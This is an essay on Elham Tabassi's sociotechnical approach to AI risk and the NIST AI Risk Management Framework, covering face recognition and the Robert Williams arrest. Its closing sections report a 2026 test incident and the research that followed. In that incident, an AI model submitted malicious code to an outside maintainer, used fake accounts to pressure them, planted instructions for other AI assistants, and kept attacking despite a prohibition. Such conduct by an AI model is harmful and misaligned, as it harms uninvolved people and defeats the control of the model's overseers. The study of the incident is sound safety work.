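# Elham Tabassi's Sociotechnical View of AI Risk

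## What Tabassi means by sociotechnical risk

Elham Tabassi is an electrical engineer who led the writing of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory US agency, published it in January 2023. Tabassi argues that AI systems are sociotechnical, meaning that their behavior and effects depend on technology, people and institutions acting together. If that is right, testing the software alone cannot establish a system's risk, because the risk also depends on who uses the system, for what purpose, on whom and under what conditions.

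Tabassi came to this position through work on measurement. Born in Iran, Tabassi moved to the United States in 1994 for a master's degree and joined NIST in 1999 as a bench scientist, working on biometrics, the recognition of people by their fingerprints, faces and other bodily traits. Tabassi's best-known work from those years is NIST Fingerprint Image Quality, an algorithm that scores the quality of fingerprint images and has since become an international standard. Tabassi began leading AI work at NIST in 2018, when the agency created its AI Innovation Lab, according to *Elham Tabassi*, a staff profile from the Washington think tank Brookings. The AI RMF followed. Brookings (2025) announced in January that Tabassi would become director of its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative on 10 March.

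### Where the word comes from

The word "sociotechnical" comes from coal mining. Around 1950, the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a British research and consulting body, had a mine owner as a client. Chen and Metcalf write in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* that new large-scale machinery should have greatly raised output per worker, but the miners were unhappy and slowed down, and the gains disappeared. Under the old method, small, stable teams each worked their own tunnel and were paid by the weight of coal they dug. This gave them quick feedback, pride in their work and other teams to compete with. The new machines needed many people at once and combined everyone's output into a single figure, so the teams lost their purpose.

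The Tavistock researchers concluded that they had to study the machinery and the miners' social organisation as one unit. When Trist, Higgin and colleagues reported on later Tavistock research in North West Durham pits, they traced this approach to the institute's first mining study, which Trist and Bamforth published in 1951.

Chen and Metcalf argue that outcomes come from the interplay between the machine and the workforce, so describing each separately would miss them. This is a stronger claim than that technology affects society. They also complain that policymakers and AI companies now use the word "sociotechnical" loosely, sometimes for anything too messy for engineers.

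Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) brought the idea to research on fairness in machine learning. Computer scientists habitually abstract a system down to its data, model and outputs, and Selbst and colleagues named five traps that this creates. The framing trap is to model only part of the system in which fairness has to hold, such as a risk score but not the judge who reads it. The portability trap is to move a tool from one social setting to another without accounting for the differences. The formalism trap is to treat a mathematical definition of fairness as everything people mean by the word. The ripple effect trap is to forget that people behave differently once the tool is introduced. The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer has to be a technology. Tabassi's argument is similar to several of these, though Tabassi makes it as a measurement scientist and focuses on what an evaluator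 should do next.

### Tabassi's statements from 2021 to 2025

NIST changed its vocabulary shortly before the AI RMF. *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), a draft report that Tabassi co-authored, listed privacy, safety, accuracy and other qualities as the "technical characteristics" that trust in AI requires, though it already urged readers to consider AI within its social system. The final version, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), came out in March 2022 without Tabassi among its authors and changed the label to "technical and socio-technical characteristics". In NIST's announcement, lead author Reva Schwartz described the stress on social context as the main difference from the draft and said that public comments had emphasised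 the same point. The view is therefore partly that of NIST and the public commenters.

In *Trustworthy AI*, testimony prepared for a House subcommittee and dated 29 September, Tabassi (2022) defined AI systems as products of the human, organisational and technical factors in their design, development and use. Tabassi argued that evaluators cannot decide whether deploying a system is warranted from accuracy measures alone. They have to weigh accuracy against the harm the system could do, and tolerate less error as the possible harm grows.

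Tabassi went a little further in *AI Risk Management*, released on 6 April 2023 by the law firm podcast Wiley Connected, calling privacy, interpretability, safety and bias "equally important" alongside the traditional measures of accuracy, robustness and reliability. Tabassi said that these qualities depend on human judgment and that no single threshold or number can capture them. Safety is a new addition; the testimony's examples of qualities directly linked to human behaviour were bias, fairness, interpretability and privacy. Both lists are illustrative, so the difference deserves little weight.

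By January 2024, Tabassi was putting more emphasis on real-world testing. She told the Associated Press that AI systems "must be tested in real-world conditions" if anyone is to understand their risks. The 2022 testimony had described a more laboratory-like plan, with evaluations to find harms before deployment and data sets that would let builders detect those harms in their own systems. The two approaches are compatible, since a trial with real users can come before full release.

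It moved again after Tabassi left NIST. Tabassi, in *Human-centered Sociotechnical Approaches to Trustworthy AI*, a 2025 talk at the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), kept the word in the title and then addressed manufacturers: how to adopt AI with more confidence, reduce liability, compete through standards and build teams of people and machines. The AI RMF appears on the slides as an "enabler of innovation". One slide still asks whom a system affects and what can go wrong. I

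 would not make much of the commercial tone,

 because the audience explains most of it, and Tabassi had told Wiley Connected two years earlier that risk management is as much about increasing benefits as about reducing harm.

All of these sources make the same central claim, that the context of use determines much of the risk and that accuracy alone is not enough to judge it. The testimony was a NIST document, written largely in the institutional "we", but Tabassi still used the term in the 2025 talk, after leaving the agency, which suggests that the view is also Tabassi's own. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern about evaluation to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with limited supervision.

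### The argument

In the AI RMF, risk combines how probable an event is with how large its consequences are. It follows almost directly that an AI system's risk depends on how it is used, which is Tabassi's starting point. Suppose a voice model is wrong one time in a hundred. In a home assistant, an error means the wrong song plays. In a tool that helps diagnose illness from a patient's voice, an error could mean that someone misses out on treatment. The error rate here is invented, but both uses are examples Tabassi gave in the Wiley Connected interview, along with face recognition on a phone.

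This alone is not enough to establish Tabassi's view, because a laboratory could measure the error rate and each organisation could then multiply it by the harm a mistake would cause in its own setting. The test itself has to account for the setting only if the setting changes what counts as good performance or how the system behaves.

Fairness illustrates Tabassi's point about human judgment. It has many mathematical definitions, and perceptions of what is fair differ between cultures and applications. Car insurers deliberately charge different premiums at different ages, and Tabassi uses this demographic disparity to show that bias is not always a fault. A test can measure the disparity, but somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. Interpretability is similar. If a model flags a tumour on a brain scan, the patient, the technician and the physician each need a different explanation,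 so whether an explanation is good depends on its audience.

Bias supplies the second. Tabassi adopts the division in NIST's bias report, which sorts the sources of bias into three kinds:

- **Computational and statistical bias** arises when data or algorithms misrepresent the population. Schwartz and colleagues, in the 2021 draft, cite the Gender Shades project, which found that face recognition systems did poorly on combinations of gender and skin type missing from their training data.
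- **Systemic bias** arises when the normal workings of institutions favour some groups over others, with or without conscious prejudice. The draft's example is ride-hailing software that learned the pattern of low-income, non-white neighbourhoods and charged the people living there more.
- **Human bias** arises in how people read information and fill in what is missing. NIST gives the case of authorities who think a person a likelier crime suspect because of the neighbourhood the person lives in.

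Better data would help with the first kind but much less with the second, because a data set that accurately reflects society can also reflect its discrimination. The third may not appear until someone looks at the output.

In the final report, Schwartz and colleagues discuss a legal case in which an assessment can pass a statistical test and still cause harm. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may unlawfully "screen out" an applicant whose disability leads to a poor result on an assessment. Checking that disabled and non-disabled applicants score equally well on average can miss this, since one person may still need an accommodation.

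For the draft, Schwartz, Tabassi and their co-authors surveyed 313 articles, books, reports and news items, held a workshop and talked to experts. This is good evidence that all three sources of bias exist and do harm, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from each. NIST illustrated its announcement with an iceberg, with technical bias above the waterline and human and systemic bias below it, but a literature survey can't establish those proportions.

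Developers build a tool for one setting and test it in something close to laboratory conditions. After release it goes "off-road", in the draft's phrase, and people use it for purposes its makers did not foresee. Some users also let the tool make their decisions without meaning to. Even in the intended setting, a tool's makers can misjudge what it does. GRADE, an algorithm for PhD admissions, was supposed to assess the quality of applicants, but its developers had no direct measure of quality. They trained it on earlier admissions decisions, so it learned the habits of admissions officers instead. A model like that could score very well on held-out data from the same records, but the score would not measure whether it picked good students.

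This is why Tabassi calls for real-world tests, and why she told the Associated Press that cognitive scientists, social scientists and "yes, philosophers" are needed. The list fits her argument fairly well. Cognitive scientists study how people read outputs, social scientists study how institutions shape data and use, and philosophers study what fairness or privacy should mean. Laboratory tests miss some risks, but it doesn't follow that tests in real use will find them. In her short public statements, Tabassi asserts that they will more than she argues for it.

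### What the view does not claim

Tabassi treats accuracy, robustness and reliability as necessary measures in every version of the argument, and the testimony proposed evaluating social aspects of performance in addition to accuracy. In *Elham Tabassi* (2024), an April episode of the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, Tabassi said that laboratory tests have to happen because they give a baseline of what a system can do and how it fails. Schwartz and colleagues likewise call computational remedies for bias vital.

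Tabassi's sociotechnical view does not imply that a human in the loop makes a system safe. People are one of the three sources of bias, and Schwartz and colleagues warn against assuming that human control or awareness will cure it. Tabassi also rejects zero risk as a goal. In her view, organisations should understand a risk and choose a response, and how much risk they accept will vary with the use.

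Tabassi's view of AI risk is politically milder than some other sociotechnical work. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) want designers and policymakers to attend to the political conditions that shape design. Tabassi does ask who is left out and who is harmed, but she mostly treats these as questions for an organisation to answer while managing its own risks.

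Tabassi treats social qualities as measurable. In the Wiley Connected interview, Tabassi said that no single number can capture them, but also that you cannot improve what you cannot measure. The two remarks are consistent if several measures, some of them qualitative, can together serve the purpose that one score serves for a fingerprint image. Tabassi also conceded that researchers understand computational bias better than systemic or human bias.

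## How the AI Risk Management Framework applies the view

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of the annual defence bill. Tabassi was already working on trustworthy and responsible AI at NIST, which had put together a programme on it in 2018 and 2019 through a competitive process. Tabassi told TIME in 2023 about presenting a vision of going "from principles to practice", which meant working out what words such as "responsible" and "ethical" would require of the people who build and use a system.

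### How NIST wrote it

NIST took about 18 months to write the framework. It put out a request for information, a concept paper and two drafts, and ran three workshops. Tabassi told Wiley Connected that more than 240 organisations took part and that NIST received more than 600 sets of comments. The contributors included psychologists, sociologists, philosophers and lawyers as well as computer scientists and statisticians. NIST consulted widely, but Tabassi gave no breakdown of the comments, and it isn't clear from these figures how much weight a philosopher's comment carried compared with a software company's.

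NIST's catalogue cites the framework under Tabassi's name alone, as Tabassi (2023), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which gives one person too much credit. The definition of risk adapts an international standard and a White House budget office circular, and the definition of an AI system comes largely from the OECD. The layout, with functions divided into categories and subcategories, follows NIST's earlier Cybersecurity Framework, which Tabassi said people had received very well. The three sources of bias come from the report by Schwartz and colleagues. Tabassi can safely be credited with pitching the project, leading it and publicly defending its choices. Tabassi told the Associated Press that NIST staff are "the ultimate authors" of what the agency produces, so the commenters supplied material and NIST decided how to use it.

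### The view in the text

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature" on its first page. NIST explains that risks and benefits "can emerge from the interplay" of technical features with how people use a system, who operates it, which other AI systems it interacts with, and its social setting. This claim is weaker than Chen and Metcalf's because "can emerge" allows that some risks may come mostly from the technology.

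NIST then gives reasons AI risk is hard to measure, most of which concern the setting where a system is used. Laboratory results may differ from results in operation. Developers often do not know how customers will use their product, and customers may not notice that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The people a system harms are not always its users. People can game metrics, which can also leave out differences between groups.

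NIST says that AI can harm a range of people and things, from individuals and communities to the environment and the planet, so an organisation that counts only its own losses isn't measuring risk as NIST defines it. NIST doesn't say how to combine an event's probability and the size of its consequences into a measure of risk, whether by multiplying them or in some other way.

NIST uses seven trustworthiness characteristics to judge a system. Tabassi said the team started from values in existing policy documents and turned them into something engineers could use. The right-hand column below is an illustration and does not come from NIST.

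| Characteristic | What NIST means by it | A question for a police face search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid and reliable | The system does its specific intended job, and keeps doing it under expected conditions | Can it find the right person from a blurred still? |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Could a false match lead to an armed arrest? |
| Secure and resilient | It resists attack and copes with unexpected change | Could someone steal the face database? |
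| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them | Does a defendant learn that police ran a search? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it works and what its output means in context | Does the detective know what a similarity score means? |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity | Did drivers agree to police searching their licence photos? |
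| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users address harmful bias and discrimination | Do false matches fall more often on one group? |

NIST calls all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI "socio-technical system attributes", including validity and reliability. The framework goes further than Tabassi did in the Wiley Connected interview, where she contrasted "traditional" measures such as accuracy with the sociotechnical ones. I think the framework's position is better, because NIST takes its definition of validation from an international standard that ties it to "a specific intended use or application". For example, a face recognition system can be valid for unlocking phones but invalid for finding suspects.

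The characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot settle it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. It says organisations should resolve trade-offs openly and be able to justify the result. NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is somewhat hard to reconcile with this advice. If the weakest characteristic sets the limit, giving up some privacy for accuracy makes sense only where accuracy is the weaker of the two, and NIST offers no common scale for comparing them.

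### Why Map comes before Measure

The practical part of the AI RMF has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Under Govern, an organisation sets up its policies, roles and training. Under Map, it establishes the context of use and the risks within it. It tests and monitors those risks under Measure, and decides what to do about them under Manage. Organisations can choose which subcategories to use and work in almost any order, but NIST expects most to start with Govern, move on to Map and keep repeating the cycle. Tabassi described Map, Measure and Manage as sitting "in a sea of governance".

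The framework puts the sociotechnical view into practice mainly through its Map function. An organisation records what a system is for, who will use it and where, which laws and norms apply, and how people will oversee it. It then estimates how likely and how large each benefit and harm would be. NIST wants people from outside the development team to contribute, including people the system may affect.

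Measure depends on these records. Evaluators choose metrics for the risks listed in Map, starting with the most significant. Eight of the 13 subcategories on evaluating a system refer back to what the organisation identified in Map. Evaluators also have to show performance in conditions similar to deployment, which they can't do until someone has described the deployment. If they start with Measure, they will probably use whatever test set is available.

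NIST says that once an organisation completes the Map function, it should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build or deploy the system at all. The process can end there, for example if the application has no good purpose, which a better test score would not change.

With this order, evaluators may never look for a risk that was missed during Map. NIST tries to limit this problem, though its measures still rely on somebody noticing the risk. It advises organisations to track unanticipated risks after deployment, give users and affected communities a way to report problems, and document any risk that they cannot measure.

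### Why NIST sets no risk tolerance

Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation will accept in pursuit of its aims. The AI RMF does not set a level of risk tolerance or list high-risk uses because, in Tabassi's view, what counts as safe or private depends on the use. Tabassi told TIME that a prescriptive rule would be too restrictive, would not fit its purpose and could stifle innovation.

NIST tells organisations to follow existing legal and professional requirements and to set a reasonable risk tolerance where there are none. It says development and deployment should stop when severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present. But the guidance is voluntary, so each organisation decides whether its own system has reached that point.

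Tabassi's argument counts against a single limit for every use of a technology, but it doesn't rule out a limit for one particular use. A legislature could cap the number of false matches in a police search without setting a cap for phones. Tabassi seems to accept this. Asked by TIME about regulation, Tabassi favoured a hybrid approach, with a common way of understanding and measuring risk across all sectors and additional standards and policy for specific uses. Tabassi also thinks laws need technical substance, because a term such as "accountable AI" is hard to enforce until someone defines it.

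Profiles are the AI RMF's version of the use-specific layer. A profile adapts the guidance to one sector, use or kind of technology, and NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then work on the gaps between them. In 2023 Tabassi said the Department of Labor was building a profile. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024.

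The organisation that chooses the risk tolerance often doesn't bear the risk. A police department can decide how many mistaken leads it will accept, but the person it arrests by mistake had no say in that decision. NIST asks organisations to consult affected communities and to document the risk that remains, though neither step gives those communities a veto.

### Face recognition with numbers

Tabassi's usual example is face recognition, which people use to unlock phones and police use to look for suspects. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A phone makes one comparison, between the face in front of it and its owner's. A stranger who picks it up has a one in a million chance of unlocking it.

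Now suppose that police compare a photo of a suspect with a database of ten million faces. They should expect ten false matches:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the errors are independent, the chance of getting no false matches is only about 1 in 22,000. If the culprit is in the database and the algorithm finds that person, there are about 11 candidates, one of whom is the culprit. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is innocent. Cutting the expected number of false matches to 0.1 would take an error rate of one in 100 million. Police could get closer to that rate by requiring a stronger match, but they would then miss more true matches.

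Spending a night in a cell for someone else's crime is also usually worse than having a stranger get into your phone. So both the likelihood and the severity of harm go up, even though the algorithm stays the same.

An error rate measured in a laboratory is enough for this arithmetic, but the rate would change with the setting. A phone photographs its owner from close up, with the owner's cooperation, while a shop camera may record a stranger from above in bad light. Police could learn little about errors on the shop footage from a rate measured on clear portraits. Detectives also have to interpret the output, and they may trust it too much.

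Here is how a police department might take the system through the four functions:

- **Govern.** The department decides who may run a search, for which crimes, who reviews the result and what training they need. It also decides what risk of arresting an innocent person it will accept, and plans for failures in software it buys from a supplier.
- **Map.** Staff record that the purpose is to produce leads, that the images are stills from shop cameras and that the database holds ten million faces. Most of the people at risk are in that database and will never use the system. Faced with ten false matches per search, the department might give up the idea, or search a database of 100,000 faces and expect 0.1.
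- **Measure.** Evaluators test poor-quality stills against a database of realistic size and report errors by group. If a tenth of the faces belong to a group with ten times the usual error rate, that group alone yields ten false matches and everyone else yields nine. Evaluators could also give detectives lists containing only innocent people and count how often they pick one.
- **Manage.** The department compares the system with ordinary detective work and decides whether to go ahead. If it does, it can require independent evidence before any arrest, tell defendants about the search, record mistakes and switch the system off if there are too many.

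The test of detectives is consistent with the AI RMF, although the framework does not include it. NIST wants organisations to measure how people and AI systems work together, and testing the algorithm alone would not reveal a detective's habits.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit. Kashmir Hill reported the case that June in the New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*. In October 2018, someone had stolen watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit, and a camera had filmed a man in a baseball cap. In March 2019, an examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a still from the video against 49 million photos, and the results included Williams's driving licence photo. At the illustrative error rate above, that search would produce 49 false matches.

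The failures fit the four functions fairly well. On Govern, Detroit's police commissioners approved a policy limiting face recognition to violent crimes and home invasions only in September 2019, six months after the search. Detectives went ahead with a shoplifting case even though the policy had been approved before the arrest. On Map, the state police did describe the purpose correctly, warning Detroit in capital letters in their report that the match was an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest.

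DataWorks Plus, the company that supplied the software, told Hill that it did not formally measure the system's accuracy or bias. Williams is Black, and NIST's tests of many face recognition algorithms, published in December 2019, showed that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

The worst mistakes came in what NIST would call the Manage function. Detectives put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams. This added little independent evidence, because the contractor was comparing the same footage with a face that the software had chosen for its resemblance. Nobody checked for an alibi, though Williams had posted a video from elsewhere at about the time of the theft. Police held him for around 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped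 the case. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid $300,000 and agreed not to make arrests on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

I think the case is good support for Tabassi's claim that people and institutions help determine the risk. The algorithm mattered too, since Williams would not have been arrested without the false match. The case can't be used to test the AI RMF, which did not exist until three years later. But it does give one reason to doubt voluntary guidance, because the detectives made the arrest despite having a clear written warning.

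### Revisions since 2025

NIST always planned to revise version 1.0. It promised a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028, and Tabassi spoke of a cycle of three to five years. Before that review, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction came in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, published after Tabassi had moved to Brookings.

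Two of those three subjects barely arise in version 1.0. Its text does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change", although one subcategory covers the environmental impact of training and running models. The third subject, diversity, is covered in one of the six Govern categories, which gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and recommends that a team diverse in demographics, disciplines and experience inform decisions. The Map function also recommends demographic diversity.

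NIST could delete this language and keep the definition of risk, the sociotechnical passage and the four functions. Most of Tabassi's method would remain if NIST also kept the calls to involve different disciplines and consult affected people. Without them, organisations would have less guidance on whom to ask when they map a system's risks, which is where the method is most likely to miss something.

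No revised version of the AI RMF appears to have come out by early December 2026. In August, NIST's resource centre still listed a revision as "in progress". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September, still listed the framework under its own name. The page's title follows a September executive order that directed agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", which Giella (2026) described in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

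NIST has continued to work on profiles. On 7 April 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The profile will point operators to specific practices to consider when they use AI.

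## Present harms and the risks of more advanced models

The harms described so far, such as a wrongful arrest or an admissions model that copies old habits, come from systems already in use. Some people worry more about what future, more capable models might do. Representative Brad Sherman raised this concern with Tabassi at the House hearing of 29 September 2022.

### Tabassi's exchange with Brad Sherman

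Sherman entered into the record an essay he had written 22 years earlier about engineered intelligence as a successor species. He compared the arrival of a new intelligence to the Neanderthals' meeting with our ancestors, and asked what anyone was doing to prevent or monitor for general intelligence, self-awareness, and ambition or a survival instinct in machines. He did not expect this to matter until the second half of the century. He thought a biological successor was more likely, because even the dumbest worm seems to care if you try to kill it, while the smartest computers did not care if you unplugged them.

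Tabassi answered that it was hard to say when, or whether, anyone would reach artificial general intelligence. When Sherman insisted that somebody would, Tabassi said NIST saw the uncertain timing as "one reason to work on foundational principles". Sherman then asked about research into a sort of governor that would keep computers useful while preventing the traits he feared, but Tabassi was aware of no such research.

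Charles Isbell, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, testified alongside Tabassi that he knew of no major research programme aimed at stopping general intelligence from emerging. He said one reason was that nobody knew how to build it. Some researchers had already started on the wider problem. In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues published *Corrigibility*, on machines that would not resist being corrected or switched off.

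Tabassi's answer is too short to reveal much about priorities. "Foundational principles" could mean the shared vocabulary and measurement methods that NIST was then developing, which would help with both present and future systems. But NIST could have a good measure of bias and still not know how to test for a survival instinct, and Tabassi didn't say how it would develop such a test.

Most of Tabassi's other answers at the hearing were about technical standards, drafting the framework and cooperation with allies, and only a few were about current uses of AI. Asked about image generators trained on artists' work without consent or payment, Tabassi called it "a serious problem" to take up in future drafts of the framework. The subjects of these answers are not evidence of what Tabassi considered most urgent, because members of Congress chose them.

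The House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023) lists Tabassi as a witness again on 18 October 2023, when two subcommittees held a joint hearing on AI risk management. In February 2024 the Commerce Department made Tabassi chief technology officer of the new US AI Safety Institute, which it had set up at NIST to work on the safety of advanced models. Taking that job shows that Tabassi was willing to work on such models, but neither the job nor the exchange with Sherman shows how Tabassi ranked present harms against future ones.

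### What NIST's Generative AI Profile covers

NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, covers both present harms and the risks of more advanced models. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including harmful bias, loss of privacy, confidently stated falsehoods and environmental damage, as well as easier access to information or capabilities for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

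Weapons come first among NIST's 12 risks only because the list is alphabetical. NIST doesn't score the risks against each other. On biological weapons, it cited research in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine offered, and noted that the danger depends on whether a lack of information is what holds attackers back. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones in those studies.

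NIST gave priority to risks with some empirical evidence, limiting the profile to these and leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. This is a sensible rule for a measurement agency, which can't write a test for a harm that nobody can describe. It also means that if the first good evidence of a risk is a serious accident, NIST will address the risk only after that accident.

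### Which risks should come first

People who would put present harms first can point to known victims, such as Robert Williams, and to causes that someone could fix now. Isbell told the hearing that risk assessment tools in criminal justice are supposed to predict whether a person will commit another crime, but they predict whether the person will be arrested and convicted again. If police already watch some neighbourhoods more closely, people there will get higher scores, which can bring more scrutiny and more arrests. Each year of delay adds victims and more skewed data for the next tool. Those affected often have little say over the system, and they have reason to object if regulators spend their limited time on harms that may never happen.

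Model-level risk comes from what a model can do or tends to do, regardless of who deploys it. The best argument for starting with this kind of risk is that a developer can remove a dangerous capability once, before release. After release, thousands of organisations would each have to guard against it, and someone who wants to build a weapon won't carry out the AI RMF's Map function. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them.

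Representative Bill Foster raised a related difficulty at the 2022 hearing. A program that calculates credit scores from a fixed data set has an enormous but finite range of behaviours, while an agent that learns from other agents has a far larger range. Foster didn't see how anyone could explain what such an agent might do in every circumstance. Mapping the context of use works less well when the organisation can't list what its system might do there.

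Part of the disagreement is about how to compare a certain harm with an unlikely but much larger one. Suppose a biased hiring system is certain to harm 10,000 people a year, and an advanced model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of harming 100 million. Multiplying probability by the number of people gives 10,000 expected victims a year in both cases. But the hiring figure could come from records, while the one in 10,000 is a guess. If the guess could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected number of victims from the advanced model could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000. Some people would also reject this calculation for disasters that can't be undone. The AI RMF can't settle the disagreement because it has no rule for combining probability and consequences.

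The two concerns need not compete if the same work reduces both. Independent testing, incident reports, a named person in charge and a way to switch the system off would help with both a biased hiring tool and an agent that breaks into computers. This position probably fits the AI RMF best, though Tabassi hasn't put it in those words. It is less convincing when money and staff are short. An agency with one vacancy still has to choose, because a fairness audit needs data about local applicants and a weapons evaluation needs biologists with security clearance.

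### The July 2026 incident

An incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, is relevant to this dispute. UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. The attack failed, and UK AISI knows of no real-world harm.

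The way UK AISI set up the test partly explains the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, its standard practice at the time, and that the test ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models. UK AISI accepted some responsibility in its August incident report. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes the institute as writing that its design choices and configurations had, to some degree, "enabled the behaviour". The activity began on 25 July, and the security team saw data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor on 28 July.

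A Map exercise might have identified this risk. The open connection put anyone the agent could reach online at risk, and none of them had agreed to take part. The incident also complicates Tabassi's call to test systems in real-world conditions, because using the live internet made the test more realistic but also put a bystander at risk.

But the set-up doesn't explain why one model took most of the unsanctioned actions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes UK AISI's count of 19 such actions across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. Bot Mutiny reports that these came from ten runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs. If those 43 are among the 122, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs, compared with about 1% for all the other models together.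 This comparison is rough because the runs may have differed in other ways.

### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the model's part in the incident. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

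Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope, but it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. The researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues are right to be troubled by those three cases. The other 22 also matter, because they show that a plain prohibition changed the behaviour far more than evidence about the victim did. Anyone who deploys an agent can write such a prohibition, so this partly supports managing the context of use. But the prohibition failed 12% of the time, so it would be a poor defence on its own.

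Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but such a file is just as likely if the maintainer is a human who uses one. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they admit their evidence is indirect and relies heavily on what the models wrote about themselves.

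The researchers next tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 simulated security challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason it gave when it held back.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
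| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

This is good evidence for model-level risk. The scenarios were the same but the rates ranged from zero to 60%, so much of the difference must come from the models. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but this was mostly because it identified practical obstacles, so it might try if the attack were easier or the model more capable.

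The tendency still depends on the situation. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 hardly ever attempted delivery in these scenarios, but they often attacked in the replays of the original incident. The replays started with an attack already under way, and a model may be more willing to continue an attack than to start one. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways. A developer who had run only the 100 scenarios would have thought these models safer than they appeared in the replays.

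Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real.

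### What the incident means for the dispute

The incident probably required both the model and its set-up, which is the kind of interplay that Tabassi's view predicts. If Mythos 5 had lacked internet access, it could have made the same choices and reached nobody. There would probably have been no attack if Opus 5.5 had been used instead. Since either change would likely have prevented the incident, it makes little sense to ask what share of it was the model's fault.

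The remedies differ more between testing and deployment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and the institute has since worked on its security, sandboxing and monitoring. A laboratory can isolate its tests from the internet, but a company that hires out an agent to fix software usually can't isolate the agent, because it needs the internet to do the job. Preventing harm then depends more on how the model tends to behave.

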